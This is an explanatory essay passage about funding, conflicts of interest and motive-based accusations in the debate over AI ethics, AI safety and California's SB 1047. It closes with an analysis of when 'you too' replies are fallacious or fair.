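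A company's interests and a researcher's sincere concerns can also coincide. Cynthia Dwork was the lead author of the 2012 Microsoft paper that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness. She told Ochigame that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising, and that her managers encouraged the work because Microsoft was developing a new advertising system and wanted to avoid trouble with regulators. Microsoft's interest helps explain why she got to work on this topic, but it doesn't affect whether her mathematics is correct.

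Ochigame's strongest evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In late 2018 its staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement about a California bill that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded that courts should not use these tools at all, but the statement set out requirements for using them responsibly. They urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito privately agreed that the Partnership's staff "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab remained a member.

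So the researchers were free to reach a conclusion the Partnership did not share, but they could not put it into the statement sent to California. This supports Ochigame's claim about influence on policy. It does not settle whether the tools are unfair, which depends on the arrest and conviction data they use. Ochigame had commitments too, and disclosed volunteering for Critical Resistance, a group that wants to abolish prisons. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues later reprinted the article in *Economies of Virtue*, alongside a chapter by Corinne Cath and Os Keyes on capital and complicity in AI ethics.

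### The conference and its sponsors

Ito's fund also helped create the conference now known as FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), a leading venue for research on algorithmic harm. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) examined its funding and leadership in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*. Its sponsors in 2021 included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Twitter, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Ford, MacArthur and Sloan foundations. At least nine members of its steering committee listed a technology company as their affiliation. Facebook also hosted a reception when the conference met in Barcelona in 2020.

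This shows that the companies had access to the field. As evidence that they also influenced its research, Young and colleagues cite one paper from the 2021 conference. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants, had funded researchers at Northeastern University to audit that software and had set the limits of the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The researchers applied a standard from US employment guidelines, under which a selection method has an adverse impact if it picks any race, sex or ethnic group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If it picks 50 of every 100 men, for example, it must pick at least 40 of every 100 women. The software passed, and Pymetrics later advertised it as "independently audited".

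Young and colleagues object that the company chose a narrow definition of fairness, and they think it unlikely that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. The second objection is more serious. If a failed audit would have gone unpublished, readers learn very little from a published pass, even if all its numbers are right, which Young and colleagues don't dispute. But this is a suspicion about what would have happened, and the auditors wrote that they had complete independence. The terms on which they could publish a bad result would be better evidence than the authors' employers, and a repeat audit without the company's money would be better still.

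Company money at FAccT also paid for criticism of companies. Google's AI ethics team, which Gebru then co-led, rented a flower shop in Barcelona to hold a fair of activist pamphlets with groups such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. Young and colleagues, who published their attack on FAccT at the conference itself, call the fair the most successful example of activists taking part in FAccT, though they think it also made Google look radical.

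All of this is a reason to expect company-funded scholars to be too gentle with companies, for example by proposing a better test where a ban is needed, but not to expect them to exaggerate present harms. It therefore does little to help a safety advocate who wants to explain away Gebru's harshness. By 2019 Microsoft, Google and DeepMind had helped to fund the AI Now Institute, which still went on to argue that companies talk about AGI for profit. None of the studies by Abdalla and Abdalla, Ochigame, or Young and colleagues measures what funded scholars think about extinction.

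### Foundation money on both sides

Critics who want to be independent of companies often turn to foundations, as Gebru did when she set up DAIR, but foundation money can also come from the industry. According to The Intercept, most of the money in the MIT-Harvard ethics fund came from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board. (Omidyar also funds The Intercept, as the article acknowledges.) Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funds AI safety, draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. If funding from technology billionaires is a reason to distrust AI safety, it is also a reason to distrust a fair amount of AI ethics.

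The ethics fund was nearly as large as Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, but each is a single commitment, so they don't show which camp is richer. Torres's total for effective altruism doesn't show this either, because it covers every cause the movement supports, including global poverty.

The number of funders may matter more than how much they give. FAccT had six foundations among its supporters in 2019, so a scholar who annoyed one of them could apply to another. AI safety researchers have depended much more on one funder, Open Philanthropy, and had fewer alternatives after Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed. A dominant funder can narrow a field without telling anyone what to write, because applicants will try to guess what it wants.

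Carla Cremer, the former effective altruist who described the internal IQ score, reported something similar. She and Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Cambridge centre that Torres had visited, wrote a paper arguing that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method. They called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written. They said they had lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators and mentors over disagreements about whether to publish it, whether effective-altruist funders might then refuse to support them or their institutions, and whether the scholars they criticised would be upset.

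They had already lost collaborators, and they feared losing funding too. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism thought this fear was unwarranted and pointed out that Open Philanthropy could not cut funding it did not provide. Another reader argued that funding is a privilege and that people who consistently make bad arguments should eventually lose it, though not for publishing this paper. Other critics within the movement replied that there will be few examples of silenced work because people who are afraid do not publish. That is true, but it also makes the fear hard to test from published work, so an anonymous survey of researchers would help.

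Cremer and Kemp thought they might suffer for their criticism, which is a good reason to believe they meant it. It also counts against the assumption that people criticise AI safety for personal gain. But they could be sincere and still wrong about the methods of existential-risk studies, so a reader has to examine those methods to judge the criticism.

### Living off the hype

Some critics depend on public excitement about AI more than on any particular funder. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* illustrates it with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps trying to sell to investors. Meta wants investors to believe its technology is extremely good at making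 people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds accepts this claim and may even help Meta raise money.

Vinsel's charge also covers academics who win grants to study the social effects of new technologies. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* reports his 2024 complaint that progressive scholars decry the harm technology does, then choose to study the latest "emerging" technologies, which few people use and which are not yet harming anyone. A Vice podcast with Vinsel as a guest extended the charge to fears of AI catastrophe, which it introduced as the sort of thing people say "when they're selling something".

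One fair way to apply the charge of criti-hype is to ask whether a criticism would still hold if the technology turned out to be much weaker than its makers claim. *Gender Shades* would still hold, because it measured errors in programs that companies were already selling. A warning that chatbots will soon replace every judge would not, and neither would the case for extinction risk, which requires very powerful AI. Safety advocates therefore share a premise with the companies selling AI, but the premise may still be true, since companies' claims about their products are sometimes accurate. Criti-hype can explain why a scholar picked one topic over another, and it gives readers a reason to check claims that came from a press release.

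Sceptics deny the hype rather than add to it in this way, but they may still need it to attract an audience. One example is Ed Zitron, a podcaster and writer who attacks the AI boom. Rose (2026), in *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust*, described him as "something of a cult figure" who is no longer quite the outsider he was. Multitude's *Ed Zitron is Pissed Off About Big Tech* lists his podcast, *Better Offline*, and a book due from Penguin Random House late in 2026. Zitron has built a following on the claim that the industry is selling something that does not work, and he would lose a good deal by announcing that he had changed his mind. So would Yudkowsky, whose book states its thesis in its title.

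Zitron also openly runs a public-relations agency, EZPR. Scientific American introduced him as its chief executive when it published *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, in which he accused OpenAI of being beholden to "ruthless capitalism". Guy Kawasaki, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Zitron keeps his writing separate from his client work and accepts only clients he respects. The agency's effect on his opinions is hard to guess. A publicist with technology clients might want to please the industry, or might find that fame as its critic brings in business. A list of his clients would help readers judge his incentives, but not whether AI companies can make a profit.

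Zitron's forecasts are a better place to start. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu disclosed personal leanings and then compared Zitron's predictions with what happened. Luu had done the same in 2022 for futurists, including Kurzweil, and found both their predictions and their reasoning generally wrong. This test works equally well on Zitron, a sceptic, and on Kurzweil, whose book introduced Torres to transhumanism, and it doesn't require knowing who pays either of them.

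### Safety advocates on the motives of sceptics

Safety advocates have told stories about their opponents' interests too. Two years before Abdalla and Abdalla, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilisation as a whole, drew on the history of tobacco in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018). He considered whether people might publicly express doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, for political ends, by which he meant some purpose other than understanding the subject better.

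He thought this could easily happen. Companies that expect to profit from AI have a motive to play down its dangers and avoid regulation. The subject is so uncertain that nobody can quickly refute a doubter, and companies could quote the many sincere doubters without having to invent any. Cigarette makers did much the same when they found scientists who already doubted the link with cancer, funded them and publicised their views.

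Baum wrote that most existing scepticism seemed to be honest debate. He was therefore warning about how companies might use sceptical arguments, and he gave no reason to think the arguments are bad.

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* raises the opposite suspicion, that talk of superintelligence does "very intentional political work". Its evidence is that governments concentrate on speculative future systems, as Britain did when it set up a taskforce to study extreme risks. Baum expects companies to deny the danger for profit, while other critics accuse them of advertising it for profit. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did sign the 2023 statement on extinction. Both suspicions could be right, about different companies or about the same company in different years. But if a profit motive can lead a company to say either thing, that motive alone cannot show which statements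 are insincere. To show that, a critic would need evidence that a company says one thing in private and another in public, like the internal documents lawyers obtained from cigarette makers.

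## What interests do industry optimists have when they call safety advocates self-interested?

The best-known accusation that safety advocates are motivated by money comes from an investor in AI companies. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, divided supporters of new AI laws into "Baptists", who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and "Bootleggers", chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). The names come from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which devout Christians supported because they thought drink was destroying the country's morals, and which made smugglers rich. Andreessen wrote that the Bootleggers in such movements often get the law they want, leaving the Baptists to wonder what went wrong.

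### Bootleggers and bar owners

The phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission when he published *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers like them because they remove the competition for a day. Yandle had spent part of the 1970s reviewing proposed regulations for the government. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared that economists like him would get the rules abolished.

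He wanted to explain why governments adopt wasteful rules and then keep them. His theory has no bearing on whether alcohol does harm. He thought such alliances worked best where the public was already worried, and the public may be right to worry.

Yandle describes Sunday closing as moving money from bartenders to bootleggers, so a bar owner who campaigns against the law also has a financial interest. Andreessen's version leaves out the bar owner, whose position resembles his own. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), told a California senator in an August 2024 letter that it had over $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers (a16z, 2024). A venture fund makes money when the companies it part-owns become more valuable, so a law that slows them down is likely to cost it money.

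Andreessen's financial interest doesn't give him a reason to welcome human extinction, since he would die too. It matters more for smaller disasters, such as a wave of fraud or a cyberattack, where his fund could keep its profits while other people bore most of the damage.

Andreessen was open about his investments, and he ends his essay by saying that he and his firm, a16z, are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. But Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay line by line, complained that Andreessen never questioned his own motives, even though he makes more money the more AI succeeds. Jacobs wasn't defending the doomers, since he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, made a similar criticism and added that a16z had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before it moved on to AI.

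Andreessen also stretches the meaning of "bootlegger". He applies it to anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic", and says AI safety experts and ethicists "are paid to be doomers". Yandle's bootlegger profits only if the law passes, whereas a university researcher gets the same salary either way. If being paid to argue for a view makes someone a bootlegger, the word also covers the people a16z pays to argue against regulation. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence. It led to a project by researchers already employed at Stanford, who had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

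Andreessen concedes that attacking people's motives is not enough and that the Baptists may be right. He gives two arguments that don't depend on anyone's pay. The first is that AI is only mathematics and code, so it has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. This argument is weak. A chess program isn't alive either, but it still plays to win, and the case for danger requires only that kind of behaviour. His second argument, that nobody has said what evidence would prove the doomers wrong, deserves an answer. But he soon returns to motives and calls AI risk a "millenarian apocalypse cult". Torres, who counts Andreessen among the believers, says much the same about the whole movement.

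Andreessen repeated the charge on his firm's podcast that summer, saying that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel". A spokesperson for the firm, a16z, declined to say which companies he meant (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*). Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, a very big company. An accusation against unnamed companies is hard to check because nobody can compare it with what those companies do.

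Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and now runs a fund that starts AI companies, made a similar accusation in the Australian Financial Review in October 2023. He said that large technology companies were creating fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, replied on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit Ng's theory of a big-company plot.

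Hinton's departure is good evidence that he means what he says, although he also gave his age, 75, as a reason for leaving. It is weaker evidence against Ng, because a company can exploit sincere warnings, as the bootleggers exploited the Baptists. The big companies' response to proposed legislation helps show what they wanted.

### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor and describe, under penalty of perjury, the serious harms a model might cause. The state could have sought penalties equal to 10 per cent of the computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed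 it on 29 September.

One of the bill's three co-sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing and protecting AI models. Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, while the bill was before the legislature. Within days, the online publication Pirate Wires (2024) said that Hendrycks could have a significant conflict of interest, because his colleagues had helped write a bill that required audits and his company might sell the tools needed for them.

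Hendrycks replied that the bill's auditors would check whether a company had done the tests it claimed, much as accountants check a firm's books. They would not judge whether the tests were good enough. He added that Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that an auditor would still need data from a testing tool, and Gray Swan had one to sell. That is a reasonable point, and it shows how the bill might have made Hendrycks money.

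Other parts of the article were weaker. It said that the lobbying group had written the bill "in all but name", but also quoted the group's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, who said that the group gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. The editors also corrected a claim that a new state agency would designate the auditors. The mistake had made the conflict look worse by suggesting that the people who wrote the bill were creating an office that could send business to Hendrycks's company.

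On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that it took no position on the bill, was not an auditing company and would not become one. It said Hendrycks had decided to divest his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity.

The company announced Hendrycks's decision to give up his shares, and Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported that he had posted on X that he would divest. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to AI safety, says that he did, and values the shares at about $20 million. That sum is uncertain because the blog based its history of the bill on anonymous supporters, and shares in a newly launched private company are hard to value. His later conduct is consistent with the promise. According to Goldman, he held no equity as an adviser to Musk's xAI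 or to the data company Scale AI, which paid him $1 and $12 a year respectively.

Divestment answers the charge that Hendrycks would profit from the bill through Gray Swan, but it does not fully answer two other charges that Pirate Wires had made. One was that he could gain power over the industry by helping to set its safety standards, and an unpaid adviser can still have influence. The other concerned the roughly $10 million his centre received from Open Philanthropy. An opponent of the bill writing in From the New World went further and said that the bill served only "AI Doom's billionaire donors". To show that those donors were bootleggers in Yandle's sense, a critic would have to explain how the bill would earn them money. If they simply agreed with its aims, they would be Baptists in his sense, even though they were wealthy.

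### The investors and Fei-Fei Li

The investors who opposed the bill disclosed their interests but did not give them up. In its letter to Wiener, a16z said that its AI holdings gave it "keen insight" into the technology, and presented this as a reason to listen. Investors probably know more than most senators about how start-ups work. But the holdings that give them this knowledge also give them a motive to oppose the bill, so readers have to assess the letter's arguments.

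Some of the letter's arguments are better than others. The letter claims that early-stage start-ups routinely exceed the $100 million threshold. As evidence, it cites the many start-ups, including several funded by a16z, that had raised well over $100 million from investors to pay for training. But a company can raise that much without spending it on a single model. The letter also lists three existing models above one of the bill's limits on computing power, but these came from Google, Meta and OpenAI, not the small businesses it expresses concern about.

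The letter makes a stronger case about the future and about modified copies. The computing power used to train AI models was growing about fourfold each year, so a fixed limit would cover more companies over time. The letter also says that the bill set no minimum cost for some altered versions of large models, so it could have covered a small company that adapted someone else's system.

To his credit, the firm's partner Martin Casado was more candid after the veto, though by then his side had already won. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" he said in December 2024 (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*). He thought someone in his position should be one voice in the debate, but admitted that he had been driving it. He hoped that academics and technologists would advise policymakers in future.

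Fei-Fei Li's case shows that leaving the matter to academics doesn't remove the problem. Li, a Stanford professor whose image database ImageNet helped start the current wave of AI, argued against the bill in Fortune. The California Chamber of Commerce reports in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* that she called the bill "well-meaning" but warned that its penalties and restrictions on open-source development would harm innovation across the country. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li in opposing the bill.

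Li is also chief executive of World Labs, which builds AI models of three-dimensional space. Fortune's profile *Fei-Fei Li* reports that the company raised $230 million in initial funding, with a16z among the lead investors. According to a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten, neither her article nor the politicians who cited it mentioned this connection. On the day of the veto, Newsom named her to a new group of advisers on AI.

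Readers of Li's article should have known about World Labs, because many of them would have trusted her as an independent professor. Disclosure would have been easy and would have left her argument intact. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about language models, responded to the argument itself in an open letter. He told Li that her account of developers' liability did not match his understanding of the bill, and that she had offered too little as an alternative.

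### What the big companies did

If the bill had been a plot by large companies to shut out competitors, they should have supported it. Astral Codex Ten reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came round after the legislators took its comments into account. The blog concludes that the three opponents proved the theory of regulatory capture "exactly wrong". (Regulatory capture is what happens when companies bend regulation to serve themselves.)

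That verdict is too strong for the theory in general, though close to right about this bill. A company can oppose one law and still want another that would suit it better. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the matter. Wiener agreed in principle, but told Bloomberg that Congress had "a very poor record" of regulating technology, as Fortune (2024) reported. To support the claim that OpenAI wanted capture by federal law, a critic would have to identify the federal law it was asking for and show how that law would have hurt start-ups.

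Opponents of the bill had interests in open-source AI as well. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, endorsed Ng's argument that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI". Meta was giving away its Llama models at the time, so a law against open models would have upset its plans. The a16z letter made the milder claim that the bill favoured closed models over open ones. A year later, a16z's Collin McCune returned to the stronger claim. In *The Precautionary Empire* (2025), he listed "banning open source" among the bill's obligations and said that the bill had passed "with nearly unanimous support", although about a quarter of the legislators who voted had opposed it.

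McCune also revived the "Baptists and bootleggers" argument, applying it to advocacy groups funded by philanthropists and established corporations. He wrote that a16z had built its own political programme to oppose them. But three of the largest AI companies had fought SB 1047, his main example of overreach, though some of the corporations funding these groups may want to stifle competition.

Supporters of the bill speculated about motives too. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that Pelosi opposed it because her investments leaned towards AI, or because she wanted to stop Wiener from competing with her daughter for a seat in Congress. It acknowledges that these explanations are "conspiratorial" and that the boring one may be enough, namely her ties with technology investors who lived in her district or gave to her campaigns. It offers no evidence to decide between them.

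The two sides argued more productively about a poll. Supporters accused the bill's opponents of commissioning a survey with loaded questions. People from both sides then agreed on a neutral wording without having to establish who was sincere, and Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25 in the resulting poll.

The fight also weakened many socialists' old assumption that people who warned about powerful AI were helping technology companies advertise it, because those people were now fighting the companies over a law. Nathan Robinson, the magazine editor who had interviewed Torres about effective altruism, changed his mind about AI for another reason. He had thought most claims about it were hype, partly because they came from people who had oversold cryptocurrency, but when he used the systems he found them powerful and alarming.

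### Accusations since the veto

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose essay had provoked him, called the attack "perplexing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers, so harming them made no sense. In November the New York Times reported that Sacks still had hundreds of technology investments, most of them in companies with some link to AI. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger", and his spokeswoman said that he had complied with the rules for government employees. He had sold some holdings to take the job, which reduced his conflict of interest but did not remove it.

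During its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI used subpoenas to look into its critics' interests. It sent them to several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, another co-sponsor of SB 1047. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode's support for Musk in the case had raised questions about who was funding it. Calvin, who had by then moved to Encode, said that Musk had nothing to do with its work, and that OpenAI had also subpoenaed his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". OpenAI could fairly ask who funds its critics, but a list of donors would have answered that.

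Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in January 2026 that executives who ask governments for more AI regulation are "deeply conflicted". They do have conflicts of interest, but so does Huang. Nvidia sells the chips their companies use to train AI, so a law that slowed training would probably reduce its sales. A reader can check very little in his remark compared with the SB 1047 letter, which discusses specific clauses and thresholds.

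*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a November 2025 essay by the founders of the start-up Mechanize, gives readers much more to assess. Mechanize wants to automate human work, and it would have no business if governments followed Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to halt the development of superintelligence. But the essay mostly doesn't discuss motives. It argues that their book relies on stories and analogies, makes no prediction testable before the catastrophe, and gets little support from the behaviour of actual language models. The essay repeats Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis but leaves out his talk of cults. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that demand by naming such a prediction, and newer models may strengthen or weaken the evidence about behaviour.

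The latest test of the cartel theory came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that commitment, while Musk posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, however, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model of its own over safety concerns.

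Under Andreessen's theory, this agreement among rivals would look suspicious, since competitors who jointly decide how fast to release products are acting somewhat like a cartel. But a company that lets evaluators into its own offices puts no burden on start-ups. Coordination on pace could burden them if the leading companies persuaded governments to impose their timetable or their compliance costs on everyone else.

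## When is "you too" a fallacy, and when is it a fair reply?

When Andreessen wrote that safety advocates raise the alarm for money, his critics answered that he makes money from AI himself. Logic textbooks illustrate this kind of reply with a father who smokes but tells his daughter not to start, because smoking is addictive and bad for her health. She answers that he smokes too.

The father's smoking doesn't show that cigarettes are harmless or non-addictive, or that his daughter would be wise to try one. Doctors established the dangers by studying large numbers of smokers, and their results would be the same if he had never smoked. If the daughter thinks his smoking proves him wrong, she has committed the tu quoque fallacy. But she may only mean that he has no right to lecture her, or that he can't really believe what he is saying. Aikin (2008) argues in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance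 of Hypocrisy* that such replies can be relevant, because they bear on whether she should trust him as a source.

### What hypocrisy can show

Someone who regularly ignores their own advice may not believe it, and there is little point in deferring to an authority who isn't saying what they think. They may also be a poor judge of the subject. A father who drinks too much has a bad record of looking after himself, so his child has some reason to get health advice elsewhere. The advice may also be too hard to follow, if even people who believe it and have the means to follow it don't.

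Aikin adds conditions that rule out many careless accusations. The circumstances have to be similar. A father who stays up past his daughter's 7:30 bedtime isn't being inconsistent, because adults need less sleep. The behaviour also has to be a habit, since a vegetarian who gives in once to a plate of ribs probably still thinks that eating meat is wrong. And it has to be fairly recent, because an atheist who was an altar boy thirty years ago has changed his mind.

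The same goes for Torres, whose old writings on transhumanism show a change of mind, not hypocrisy. A fairer reply is that in 2022 Torres warned about superintelligence by multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss, after attacking longtermists for much the same arithmetic.

Sometimes a charge of hypocrisy helps the accused person's case. Critics called Al Gore a hypocrite for travelling by plane while campaigning against carbon emissions. Aikin replies that if a man with Gore's money and motivation can't avoid flying, this is evidence of how much governments and industry have to change. He calls this kind of reply "tu quoque judo". He compares Gore to a passenger in a train robbery who stays seated while saying that everyone should rush the robber together. The passenger isn't a hypocrite, because anyone who rushes the robber alone will get shot.

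The head of an AI laboratory who calls for an industry-wide slowdown while continuing to train models could give the same defence. But an insincere one would act the same way, so the laboratory's support for a law that would bind both it and its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity. The defence suits Gebru better because she complained in print about having to depend on foundations, so bringing up her donors gives another example of the problem she described.

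In debates about AI, "you too" can stand for at least five different arguments. In the numbered steps below, "you" is the critic who made the first accusation and "I" is the person replying.

### "Your claim is false because you are biased too"

1. You claim that AI will not cause a catastrophe.
2. You are biased, just as you said I was.
3. Therefore, AI will cause a catastrophe.

"You too" is a fallacy when someone uses it to infer that a claim is false because the speaker is biased, as in "You earn your living by saying that AI is safe, so it must be dangerous." If the person who says this predicts an AI catastrophe and is also biased, the same reasoning proves that AI is safe. The reasoning can't be good if it proves both that AI is dangerous and that it is safe.

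*Tu Quoque?* (2002), a conference paper on the fallacy, describes the mistake as confusing the truth of a statement with facts about the person who makes it. It allows an exception when the statement covers the speaker. If a researcher says that every AI researcher repeats what their funders want to hear, but that researcher's own work plainly does not, the speaker's conduct is relevant because it shows that the claim is false.

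### "Your word deserves no more trust than mine"

1. You say that people should not take my word about AI, because I gain if they believe me.
2. You gain about as much if they disbelieve me.
3. Each of us has offered only our word, and nothing else makes you more reliable than me.
4. Therefore, people have no reason to take your word over mine.

"You too" is a fair reply when its premises are true. A charity might tell an investor, "You distrust us because we live on donations, but your shares will fall if people believe us." The charity would need to compare the two interests, since a small grant and a large shareholding may not be equally tempting.

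The third premise fails as soon as one side offers an argument that others can check. Aikin grants that pointing out someone's hypocrisy is superfluous if no one can find a fault in their argument. But he adds that bad arguments often look good to people who don't know the field. For them, signs of insincerity or incompetence are a reason to suspect that the speaker has picked the convenient evidence and left out the standard objections. So the investor's shares matter more to a newspaper reader than to an engineer who can test the investor's claims.

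Using this reply often can drive people out of the debate. Aikin warns that people who are losing an argument can attack their opponent's character, make the conversation unpleasant, and claim victory when the opponent withdraws. A young researcher who expects questions about every past grant may decide not to speak.

### "You apply a standard that you would not accept for yourself"

1. You reject my belief because of who paid for the research behind it.
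2. Someone with a similar interest paid for the research behind your belief.
3. You do not reject your own belief for that reason, or would not if the question came up.
4. There is no relevant difference between the two cases.
5. Therefore, you are using a double standard, and the funding does not justify treating the two beliefs differently.

This reply is fair if the fourth premise is true, and that is usually the premise in dispute. For example, someone might reply, "You threw out a study of extinction because a billionaire paid for it, then cited a study of biased software that another billionaire paid for." Google questioned the Campaign for Accountability's research because Oracle had funded the group, and Abdalla and Abdalla question research that Google funds. Anyone who accepts one of these complaints and rejects the other should be able to name a difference. There may be a good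 one, such as that only one funder had a say in the conclusions.

The third premise includes what the critic would do, because many critics have never faced the reversed case. Anderson, Aikin and colleagues (2011) study replies of this kind in *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance*. Subjunctive inconsistency is a conflict between what someone says now and what they would say or do if their circumstances were different. The main pattern they describe has three premises: a person now denies some claim, they would accept it in another situation, and that situation is better for judging it. The conclusion is that the claim is true, or at least that the person isn't justified in denying it.

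Anderson and colleagues give the example of a supporter of the Tennessee Titans, an American football team, who thinks journalists are unfair to call the team dirty. A critic might reply that he would see the fouls if he supported another team. This is a good reply because loyalty distorts what supporters see. In 1954 the psychologists Hastorf and Cantril reported that Dartmouth and Princeton supporters interpreted the same game in ways that flattered their own team. Opponents of the death penalty often hear a worse reply, that they would want it if someone murdered their child. Perhaps they would, but grief makes people worse at judging what punishment a crime deserves. Anderson and colleagues therefore ask whether the imagined change would improve the person's judgement or distort it.

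By this test, it is reasonable to say to an investor, "You would worry more about AI if you didn't own shares in it." It is not reasonable to say to a critic, "You would stop criticising that laboratory if it offered you a million dollars a year," even if true, because the money would make the critic a worse judge. People also don't always approve of what they would do under pressure. Anderson and colleagues make this point about a general who excuses firebombing civilians by saying the other side would have done the same.

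The reversed case is a useful test for a genealogical critic too. Suppose civil-rights lawyers had founded AI safety and eugenicists had founded AI ethics. If the critic still wouldn't believe in the danger of extinction, the history isn't what persuades them, and they should give the reasons that do. If they would believe in it, they have to explain why the founders matter so much to a question about machines.

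In his commentary on the paper, Christoph Lumer says he thinks that even the good examples are not good arguments. No situation guarantees a true judgement, and people without shares make mistakes too. Anderson and colleagues could say only that people in one situation are right more often, but checking this would require already knowing the right answers. Lumer also notes that they treat strong feeling as an obstacle in the football and death-penalty cases, but require empathy from politicians who favour harsh punishments in schools. The person under attack can also deny that they would change their mind, and probably knows better than the accuser whether they would.

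In their reply, Anderson and colleagues imagine someone who says that Odysseus never gets home in the *Odyssey*, but who would change their mind after reading to the end. Even someone who doesn't know how the book ends can see that reading all of it is better than reading half.

This answers Lumer when the person lacks information, like a critic who attacks a safety bill without having read it, but it doesn't help much when the person has a stake in the answer. We can't compare how accurately people with and without shares predict human extinction, because nobody has a record of correct forecasts about it. Telling an investor that they would think differently without the shares therefore gives them a good reason to reconsider, as Lumer recommends, but doesn't show that they are wrong.

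### "Your standard leads to a conclusion you reject"

1. You hold that descent from eugenics discredits a body of ideas.
2. Modern statistics has such a descent, because Galton, the eugenicist, also developed the study of correlation.
3. Therefore, your standard discredits modern statistics.
4. You do not think that modern statistics is discredited.
5. Therefore, you must change your standard or your opinion of statistics.

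The reasoning is valid, and I can use it without believing the critic's standard. I can say, "If eugenics discredits AI safety, it also discredits the statistics you use to measure bias in AI." I don't need to accuse the critic of bad faith, since they may never have noticed that their standard has this consequence.

This is close to what "ad hominem" once meant. Matthews, in *Attacking authority*, quotes John Locke, who in 1690 described it as pressing someone "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately thought the method was fair if people were honest that it proves only that "this man is bound to admit it", not that the claim is true. It becomes a fallacy when the speaker claims to have proved the point for everyone.

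So in the example, I have not shown that AI safety is sound. Lumer argues more generally that any "you too" reply points to a contradiction, which shows that at least one of two claims is false but not which one. He regards the reply as a fair request for the critic to make their views consistent, in whatever way they choose.

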